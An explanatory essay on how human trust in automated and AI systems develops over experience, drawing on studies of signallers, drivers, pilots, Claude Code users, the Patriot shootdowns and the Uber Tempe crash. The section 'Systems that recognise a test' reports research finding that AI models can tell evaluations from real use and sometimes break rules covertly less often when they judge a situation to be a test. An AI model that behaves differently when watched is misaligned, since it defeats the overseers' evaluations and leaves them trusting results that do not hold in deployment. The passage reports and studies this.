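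The proposed training also includes cases in which the car acts correctly but surprisingly, such as when it reacts to a hazard the driver has not seen. These cases matter because drivers can cause an accident by resisting a system that is working. Miller cites 1997 research which found that drivers unfamiliar with antilock brakes were sometimes startled by them and inadvertently stopped them from working. Training that consists only of failures could encourage the same mistake.

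### Training people who use AI tools

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which was poor preparation for the next 40, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

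The radiologists began with a run of correct suggestions, whereas failure training would have included some errors at that stage. No group started with errors, so the experiment cannot show that this would have helped. It does suggest that working with a system that makes mistakes is not enough, since the radiologists did badly on average across a dozen wrong suggestions. People have to find out that the advice was wrong, as the experiment by Jones and colleagues also showed. The AutoCAMS trainees who encountered faults that the automation missed also received feedback. A review of AI in the treatment of sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not test them.

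Many recent attempts to prepare users rely on telling them about errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier studies of the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, of descriptions of where a model fails, and of training in prompt engineering (wording requests well). *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines a method that automatically looks for patterns in a language model's mistakes and teaches users to avoid using the model for questions that fit those patterns. This can work only if the patterns are accurate, and a trainer who stages the wrong kind of errors would have the same problem.

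The 2025 paper also questions how researchers measure success. Suppose a language model answers 5 of 20 difficult four-option questions correctly. A user who has learned not to trust it on such questions, but cannot answer them herself, will guess and also get about 5 right. Her score is the same, although her judgement of the model is much better. Researchers therefore need to ask users when they would rely on the model and also count their correct answers.

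*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) comes closer to failure training for AI users. It borrows from research on misinformation, in which people are shown a weakened form of a misleading argument to help them resist it later. In the courses it describes, students at first accepted AI answers uncritically and began to question them after a failure with real consequences. These are a teacher's informal observations, and students might have become more critical during any course about AI. The paper calls for a randomized trial comparing this teaching with ordinary instruction and no instruction, and for tests of whether practice with one kind of AI error protects against others. The trial would also need to follow students for some time, because without a reminder, protection against misinformation weakens after about 13 days.

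## How do judgements change over months and years of real use?

The training experiments lasted hours, and the final test came weeks later at most, but a rail signaller may supervise the same automation for decades. To learn how judgements develop over such periods, researchers have to study people at work or on the road, where nobody controls how often the automation fails or who keeps using it.

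### Signallers with years of experience

On parts of the British railway, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set a route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers make sure that it sets the right routes at the right time. ARS does not show what it will do next, so they have to judge from experience when to step in. They seldom switch it off completely, but they often switch it off on one section of track or set a route themselves before ARS does.

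Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers, all men who had worked with ARS for at least five years, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. A researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and noted every five seconds whether he was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or in "quiet time", which meant doing something unrelated, such as reading a newspaper. Afterwards the signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale, ending with "I trust ARS".

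On average the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% in quiet time. Most interventions took about eight seconds, so they made roughly 60 in 90 minutes, or one every minute and a half. But intervention ranged from 1% to 19% of the time between individuals, and quiet time from 4% to 66%, although signallers at the same workstation were dealing with almost the same trains. Some of this was probably day-to-day variation, since one man intervened far more on one day than on another, even though the same workstation was running smoothly both times.

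Balfe and colleagues then compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. The frequent interveners trusted ARS less, found it less predictable and said they understood less well how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also had less faith that it would cope when they had no reason to expect it to. The two groups did not differ reliably in how they judged ARS's competence or in whether they felt they could count on it to do its job, which was the question the milk-plant studies had used to ask about dependability.

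From this, Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. That goes further than their data, because the signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions. As in the milk-plant regressions, this shared opinion could not show up as a difference between them. The result is better read as showing what still divides operators once they agree that a system is reliable.

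Even that reading depends on 13 people. Balfe and colleagues found significant differences on seven of 19 statements, when about one would be expected by chance. But a signaller's answers to similar statements tend to be correlated, so the seven are not independent. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Frequent intervention could cause poor understanding as well as result from it, because a signaller who sets a route before ARS acts never sees which route it would have chosen.

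The answers also give a rare picture of what operators think of a machine after years of using it. Overall trust was neutral on average, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted ARS. Most thought it less competent than themselves. They agreed that it worked well on normal days but strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption, so their judgement resembles the ship's officer's "dependable, except in cross-currents". Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers come to trust ARS in some situations and take control in the others. Unfortunately, signallers most need help during disruption, because that is when they are busiest.

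### Drivers after hours, weeks and years

Drivers can settle on an opinion much faster. In the study of adaptive cruise control by Beggiato and colleagues, trust levelled off after the fifth drive, when the fifteen drivers had covered only 185 kilometres in about three and a half hours. Trust, acceptance and learning all followed the power law of learning, in which each repetition brings a smaller improvement than the last. None declined over the remaining drives.

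A power law with invented values can help explain that plateau. Suppose that after *n* drives, the gap between a driver's trust and its eventual level is 1/*n* of what it was after the first drive. By the fifth drive, 80% of the original gap has closed, and the next five drives close only another 10% of it. Her trust is still rising at the tenth drive, but the change would be hard to see in a sample of fifteen drivers.

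Ratings cannot show whether a driver is still watching the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *ADAS Exposure and Driver Workload* (2023), conducted with the University of Utah, tracked the workload, arousal and attentiveness of drivers of Level 2 cars for several weeks as they became more familiar with the automation. These measures usefully supplement ratings, but a driver's workload may fall either because she has learned where to look or because she has stopped looking. A driver who has stopped looking gains little from the experience because, as Walker and colleagues point out, other activities prevent drivers from observing what the system does.

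Some of the Tesla drivers Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed had used FSD for years, one for five. One driver said he usually knew what the car would do, but that he "never fully trust[s] it". Some had become better at recognising early signs of trouble, such as certain lane markings or junction layouts.

Drivers also used what they had learned to decide where to switch the system on. One driver used it only in traffic and on road trips, another used it on a stretch of road he knew it handled well, and a third avoided using it on city streets because it made more bad decisions there. Some corrected the system without switching it off. Two of them pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction or stop sign, much as a signaller sets one route himself and leaves the rest to ARS. Such corrections would not show up in an experiment that records only whether automation is on or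 off.

Dramatic events influenced these drivers too. One said that another vehicle ran a red light and his car "swerved right out of the way", and he believed the car had saved him. Mukherjee and colleagues report that drivers who had such experiences often felt more comfortable using the system in a wider range of situations. But a driver cannot know whether she would have avoided the collision herself, and swerving round a car at a junction is weak evidence that the system can, for example, merge safely in heavy rain.

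Experience also changed the drivers' opinions of themselves. One felt nervous when he went back to driving by hand, and another sometimes turned FSD off "just to stay sharp". Lee and Moray found that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. If so, a driver who loses confidence in her own driving will rely on the car more, even if she trusts it no more than before. Growing use over the years therefore does not necessarily mean that trust has grown.

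### Pilots and a system they may never need

Fighter pilots have almost no chance to learn about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) by watching it succeed. The system briefly takes control of an F-16 and corrects its flight path when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because high acceleration has made the pilot lose consciousness. Pilots never see it prevent a crash unless they get into that situation, and they can't watch it if they are unconscious.

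According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air safety investigators, engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983, and pilots met it with "fierce resistance" despite its potential to save lives. Earlier interviews with test pilots, which Balfe and colleagues summarize, suggest that their trust depended on how often the system gave false alarms, how well it performed, how transparent it was and whether they were familiar with the manoeuvre it flew. A pilot who has never flown an alarming manoeuvre cannot judge it against what she would have done.

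The US Air Force planned to follow pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS after it entered service. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust develops. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. Slides published by the National Academies give the sample for 2015 to 2018 as about 500 F-16 pilots. The Air Force had helped to develop the system it was studying, but it had good reason to want to hear complaints, because pilots who disliked the system were an obstacle to using it.

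Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially did not really like a system that takes full control of their aircraft, but that it had saved four pilots' lives since 2014. Even if all four were among the 500 pilots in the sample, only one in 125 would have had that experience. The saves could have affected other pilots' trust only through reports, such as official briefings or stories told in the squadron. ASASI lists the system's visibility among the things that fostered trust, along with interviews and surveys of pilots, transparent design and repeated redesign. Because all of these happened in the same programme, nobody can say how much the saves contributed.

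Reports of saves give pilots evidence they could hardly get for themselves. An individual pilot is more likely to experience an unnecessary intervention than a necessary one, so her own experience could easily make the system look worse than it is. Reports may have the opposite bias, because a pilot can't work out a success rate from four saves without also knowing how many times the system should have acted and did not. If it had been needed eight times, for example, four saves would be a poor record.

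### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as editing files and running programs. Agents' detailed usage logs let developers study far more people than they could by observing them in person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt the agent while it is working.

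Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users rarely needing to interrupt because they check each action in advance, and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

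Anthropic was measuring its own product and has a commercial interest in finding that people can safely give it more freedom. It also used Claude to classify much of the data. The approval and interruption rates depend less on that classification than many of its other results do, but the interpretation of them is still the company's. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since 9% is almost twice 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted.

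People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. A rising interruption rate could partly reflect impatience, or harder tasks that need more instructions, as Anthropic acknowledges.

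Some of the rise in interruptions may come from the switch to automatic approval. Suppose that people at every level of experience interrupt at the same two rates, one for sessions with automatic approval and another for the rest, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If automatic approval then grows from 20% to 40% of sessions, interruptions can rise from 5% to 9% only if the rate is 21% with automatic approval and 1% without it. A twentyfold difference seems too large, so something else probably changed as well. People may have been paying closer attention, but the logs do not record what they were looking at.

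A second report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. One instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice.

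This expertise is knowledge of the subject, not experience with the agent, and Claude rated it from the transcripts. The raw figures for novices and experts differ by 140%, but much of that difference came from the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the task and several other factors, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. Still, the finding suggests that delegating more isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. An expert can specify the work more precisely at the start and is better placed to notice when the result is wrong.

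There is less independent evidence. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This is consistent with the rise in automatic approval but does not show whether these developers check less. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combines Claude Code logs from outside Anthropic with records of work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The combined data could help show whether work done with less supervision turns out worse, which approval rates do not measure. But the study's data are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

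### Do experienced operators watch for exceptions instead?

The signallers are the best evidence that experienced people keep supervising after they stop checking every action. They couldn't approve each route in advance, because ARS doesn't announce them, so they divided their attention according to what they expected. In active monitoring, which took up 21% of the time, they sat forward and watched the screens. When waiting for the right moment to intervene, they often kept a hand on the trackerball. In passive monitoring, which took up 27%, they sat back. They often intervened after a passive spell, so they must have been taking in at least some of what the screens showed. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

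Balfe and colleagues consider this an effective way to keep the effort of monitoring down, a more favourable view than the usual one that automation makes people passive and inattentive. A signaller who knows that conflicts arise at one junction when the express is late can relax until then. Signallers' trust in ARS predicted how often they intervened but not how much they monitored, so those who distrusted it apparently did not watch it more than the others.

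Some Tesla drivers described a similar arrangement as hard work. One said that he had to watch both the traffic and the car's reaction to it, like "almost 2 sets of drivers". Drivers cannot relax between exceptions as much as signallers can, because they have seconds to respond rather than the minutes a signaller may have. Over time the drivers found supervision easier, but unexpected manoeuvres made some of them more alert again.

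Watching for exceptions works only if the operator can see that something is going wrong and stop it before it does serious harm. Coding meets these conditions unusually well, because people can test a program and undo most changes before releasing it. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The researchers who had to keep checking their AI tools' output may have been in that position, since a literature review cannot be tested by running it.

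An action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email to a customer, still needs approval beforehand. Such actions seem to be rare: Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. A user could therefore approve those individually and let the rest run, so she would have far fewer requests to read and more reason to read each one. However, Claude itself produced the estimate, and the user would be depending on the system to recognise which actions are irreversible.

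### Users who left and systems that changed

None of these studies follows the same people as they move from checking every action to watching for exceptions. Balfe and colleagues studied the signallers only after they had years of experience, and the Tesla drivers described their past from memory. Anthropic's curves compare accounts with different numbers of sessions, and many people who try a tool never reach 750.

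People who dislike a system tend to stop using it, so average use of automatic approval can rise even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose that 80 of 100 new users are cautious and automatically approve 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are eager and approve 60%. The average is 20%. If only 8 cautious users and 12 eager ones remain later, behaving as before, the average is 40%. This effect could in principle account for all of the rise in Anthropic's figures. The curve includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the results appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from casual users from the beginning.

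The same problem affects the interviews with Tesla drivers, because Mukherjee and colleagues recruited only active users with at least six months' experience. Someone who paid for FSD, had two frightening drives and never switched it on again could not take part. Anthropic's second report gives a hint of how people give up on a system. Novices quit without producing any code in 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Signallers cannot stop using ARS so easily, since it comes with the workstation. This may be one reason lasting distrust shows up among them and hardly at all among people who chose their system.

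Updates also make it hard to tell whether trust grows because users gain experience or because the software improves. A user's 750th session usually runs on a better model than her tenth. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the number of times they intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They may have learned to trust the agent, or it may have needed less help. Similarly, a driver who said his Tesla did less needless braking than before was describing a newer version of the software. If his trust rose, it could have been because the software improved, not because he had learned more about the old version.

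Developers could use their existing logs to separate these explanations. Comparing the early and late sessions of each person who stayed would remove the effect of people leaving. Comparing new and experienced users in the same week, on the same version and on similar tasks, would remove most of the effect of updates. To learn why the others left, researchers would have to contact them and ask what the system did the last time they tried it.

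## Why can long experience still give a wrong judgement?

Years of use without trouble make a machine feel dependable, and they nearly prove that it doesn't fail often. They prove much less about rare failures than most people expect, even if the software, the conditions and the operator all stay the same.

### What 300 clean uses prove

Suppose an operator has used a controller 300 times without seeing it fail. If it fails at random on a share *p* of its uses, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A controller that fails on 5% of uses would almost never succeed 300 times in a row. One that fails on 1% of uses would do so about 5% of the time.

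Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on a failure rate at the value that would give a record with no failures only a 5% chance. For *n* uses, this is the *p* that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so *p* is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a bound of 1% after 300 uses without a failure.

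| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of never having seen a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A driver who makes two trips a day would need 41 years without a failure to bring the upper bound on her car's failure rate down to one in 10,000 trips. Even 300 trips without a failure hardly help her tell a fairly good car from a very good one. If she starts out thinking it equally likely that her car fails once in 1,000 trips or once in 10,000, those 300 trips should raise her probability of having the better car only from 50% to 57%.

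The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and the operator may have other reasons to expect that, such as the manufacturer's tests or other people's experience. The bound also matters more when a failure would do more harm. A possible failure rate of 1% is tolerable if a failure wastes a minute, but not if it can kill someone.

The rule works only if the 300 uses resemble the next one. If only three of them were in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 63%. The rule also works only if the operator would have noticed a failure, which becomes less certain the longer a machine works well.

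### Fewer looks, fewer failures seen

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of what they called automation-induced complacency. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with system malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

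People noticed about 82% of the automated routine's misses when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes, and there was no difference when monitoring was their only task.

Failures were equally common on average in the constant and changing conditions, so a lower failure rate cannot explain why people missed more of them under constant automation. The constancy itself seems to have made people look less, and so miss the evidence that would have corrected them. The routine that caught 14 of 16 malfunctions missed 12.5% of them. If people noticed a third of those misses, they would have seen it miss about 4%, and would have had some reason to watch it even less.

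Neville Moray replied that such operators may be dividing their attention well, and there is some mathematical support for this. Suppose each look takes one unit of effort, faults begin at random λ times an hour on average, and an unnoticed fault does *h* units of harm an hour. If the operator looks every *T* hours, a fault lasts T/2 hours on average before she sees it. Her total loss per hour, in effort and harm, is therefore 1/T + λhT/2, which is smallest when T = √(2/(λh)).

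If a fault occurs once in 100 hours and does 200 units of harm for each hour it lasts, the operator should look once an hour. If faults become 100 times rarer, she should look every ten hours. Each fault then lasts five hours on average instead of half an hour, but her total loss falls from 2 units an hour to 0.2. An experimenter who measured only how quickly she found faults would call her complacent, although she is looking as often as she should.

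This defence is sound when the operator knows roughly how often faults occur. She can learn the rate even if she rarely looks, provided each fault stays on the screen until someone deals with it. But if faults disappear without a trace before her next look, she won't learn the rate, and each fault she misses makes looking seem less worthwhile. The defence also fits the 1993 experiment poorly, because even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight. The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that staging failures in training can interrupt the cycle of missing faults and seeing less reason to look, at least for the kind of failure that trainees have met.

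### Old records and new software

A software update can change how a machine behaves, so experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. If a car receives new software every month, a driver who makes two trips a day makes only about 60 trips on each version, and 60 trips without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 5% per trip. Most updates presumably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so some of her earlier trips are still relevant, but she seldom knows which ones.

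In another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates using the same kind of assembly-line task in which workers learned where Marvin failed. Once people had learned where the system made errors, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate one. People did better if the new version failed where they already expected errors. If it failed where the old version had succeeded, they did worse than before the update, even though the new version made fewer errors overall.

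In the earlier Marvin example, a worker who had learned to override the system on the 8 small circles among 100 objects earned 368 cents. Suppose an update makes the system right about 95 objects, including all the small circles, but wrong about 5 large squares. If she carries on as before, she overrides 8 correct recommendations and accepts 5 wrong ones, and her earnings fall to 268 cents. If the 5 remaining errors had all been small circles, she would still have earned 368 cents.

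Bansal and colleagues call this property compatibility and measure it as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 87 out of 92, or about 95%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three realistic prediction tasks, and proposed penalising new errors during training. A developer who reports only that accuracy rose from 92% to 95% therefore doesn't tell experienced users what they most need to know, which is how often the new version fails on cases the old one got right.

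Experience can also mislead when conditions change, even if the machine stays the same. An autopilot might fail on 0.1% of occasions in sheltered water and 20% in strong cross-currents. On a route where one occasion in 1,000 involves a strong cross-current, about 70% of officers would see no failure in 300 occasions. If the company moves the ship to a route where one occasion in ten does, the overall failure rate rises from 0.12% to about 2%. An officer's clean record from the old route, though accurate, would then be a poor guide to the new one.

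### Systems that recognise a test

Operators can try to fill gaps in their record with probes, but a probe is informative only if the system behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in many of its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Buyers therefore couldn't judge how much these cars polluted on the road from their test results, however many they read.

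Even a suspicion that a controller can detect trials makes them less informative. In the earlier example of the plant controller, five successful trials raised the operator's probability of having a good controller from 50% to 91%. If half of all poor controllers would detect a trial and perform as well as good ones until it ended, five successes would raise her probability only to about 65%, below the 69% she needed before relying on the controller was worthwhile.

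Some AI models can tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test sometimes changed what a model did. Models broke rules covertly less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Both studies used models from 2025, so the figures may not fit newer ones.

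These results apply more to formal evaluations than to an ordinary user's tests. A user who tests a model on a task from last week's work gives it a prompt that looks like real use. Artificial puzzles are easier for a model to identify as tests. The opposite problem is probably more common with cars. The driver watches more closely when she is testing the car than she will on her way home, although the car cannot detect the test.

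### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Razin and Alexander partly blamed confidence from earlier successes for Patriot mistakenly shooting down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, in the Iraq war. The official reports on the two incidents describe more fully what the Patriot crews had and had not experienced.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a review that he and other Army researchers carried out after the shootings. Patriot had seemed to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and afterwards its organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". But that success was uncertain. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991 and cites critics who argued that many Patriots had missed their Scuds. According to an Army briefing quoted in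 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened.

During the 2003 Iraq war, nearly everything in the air was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The Board estimated that some 60 Patriot units had observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable error could lead to one being fired on. If the system misidentified one aircraft in a million observations, a crew that made 41,000 observations would have a 96% chance of never seeing a misidentification.

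Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but two of the 11 targets that American units engaged, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The first figure would help a pilot decide whether to fly past a Patriot battery, while a crew deciding whether to fire needs something closer to the second. The crew can't get that from a long record of friendly aircraft passing safely.

The Army had seen identification failures in tests and exercises, but Patriot crews had not learned from them. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information did not reach operator training, and software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many exercises.

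The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not respond to an electronic identification request. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures.

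The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists training as only one of eight contributory factors. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, covering weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. If the battery had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

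Patriot shot down the F/A-18 after commanders had tried to make the system safer. According to Hawley, they kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, to allow a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18. The officer could not have predicted the order's effect under the new arrangement from earlier experience of giving it.

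Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot in automatic mode, so he is not a neutral witness. His account also weakens the idea that long experience misled the operators, because the Army often put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Much of their trust probably came from the institution and not from anything they had seen Patriot do. Closer attention to the screen would not have been enough to save the Tornado. The Patriot crew were already watching the screen, but the information on it was wrong and they had little else to check it against.

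### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed account of what the car and its operator were doing.

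The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Even if she had never seen a serious failure, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as about 4% per trip. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, which would be far better evidence if most of those trips had tested the same thing, but few can have included someone crossing directly in front of the car. The city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number. The road had also had no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years.

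Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and she and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves. But she had probably never seen the car fail to recognise one in its path. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Earlier jaywalkers may have been easier to classify, or out of the car's path before a misclassification mattered. If so, every safe encounter made the car look more capable than it was.

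This time the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left.

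The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same section of road about 23 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

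The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but the evidence shows where she looked and doesn't establish what she thought of the car. Someone may watch television on a dull night shift because she trusts the automation, or because she is bored and doesn't expect anyone to check. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The reviews Uber did carry out caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in roughly the ten months before the crash.

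Uber's other decisions had made the car depend heavily on the operator's attention. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

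When Uber resumed testing that December, it used safety measures that don't depend on the operator judging the car accurately. It put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
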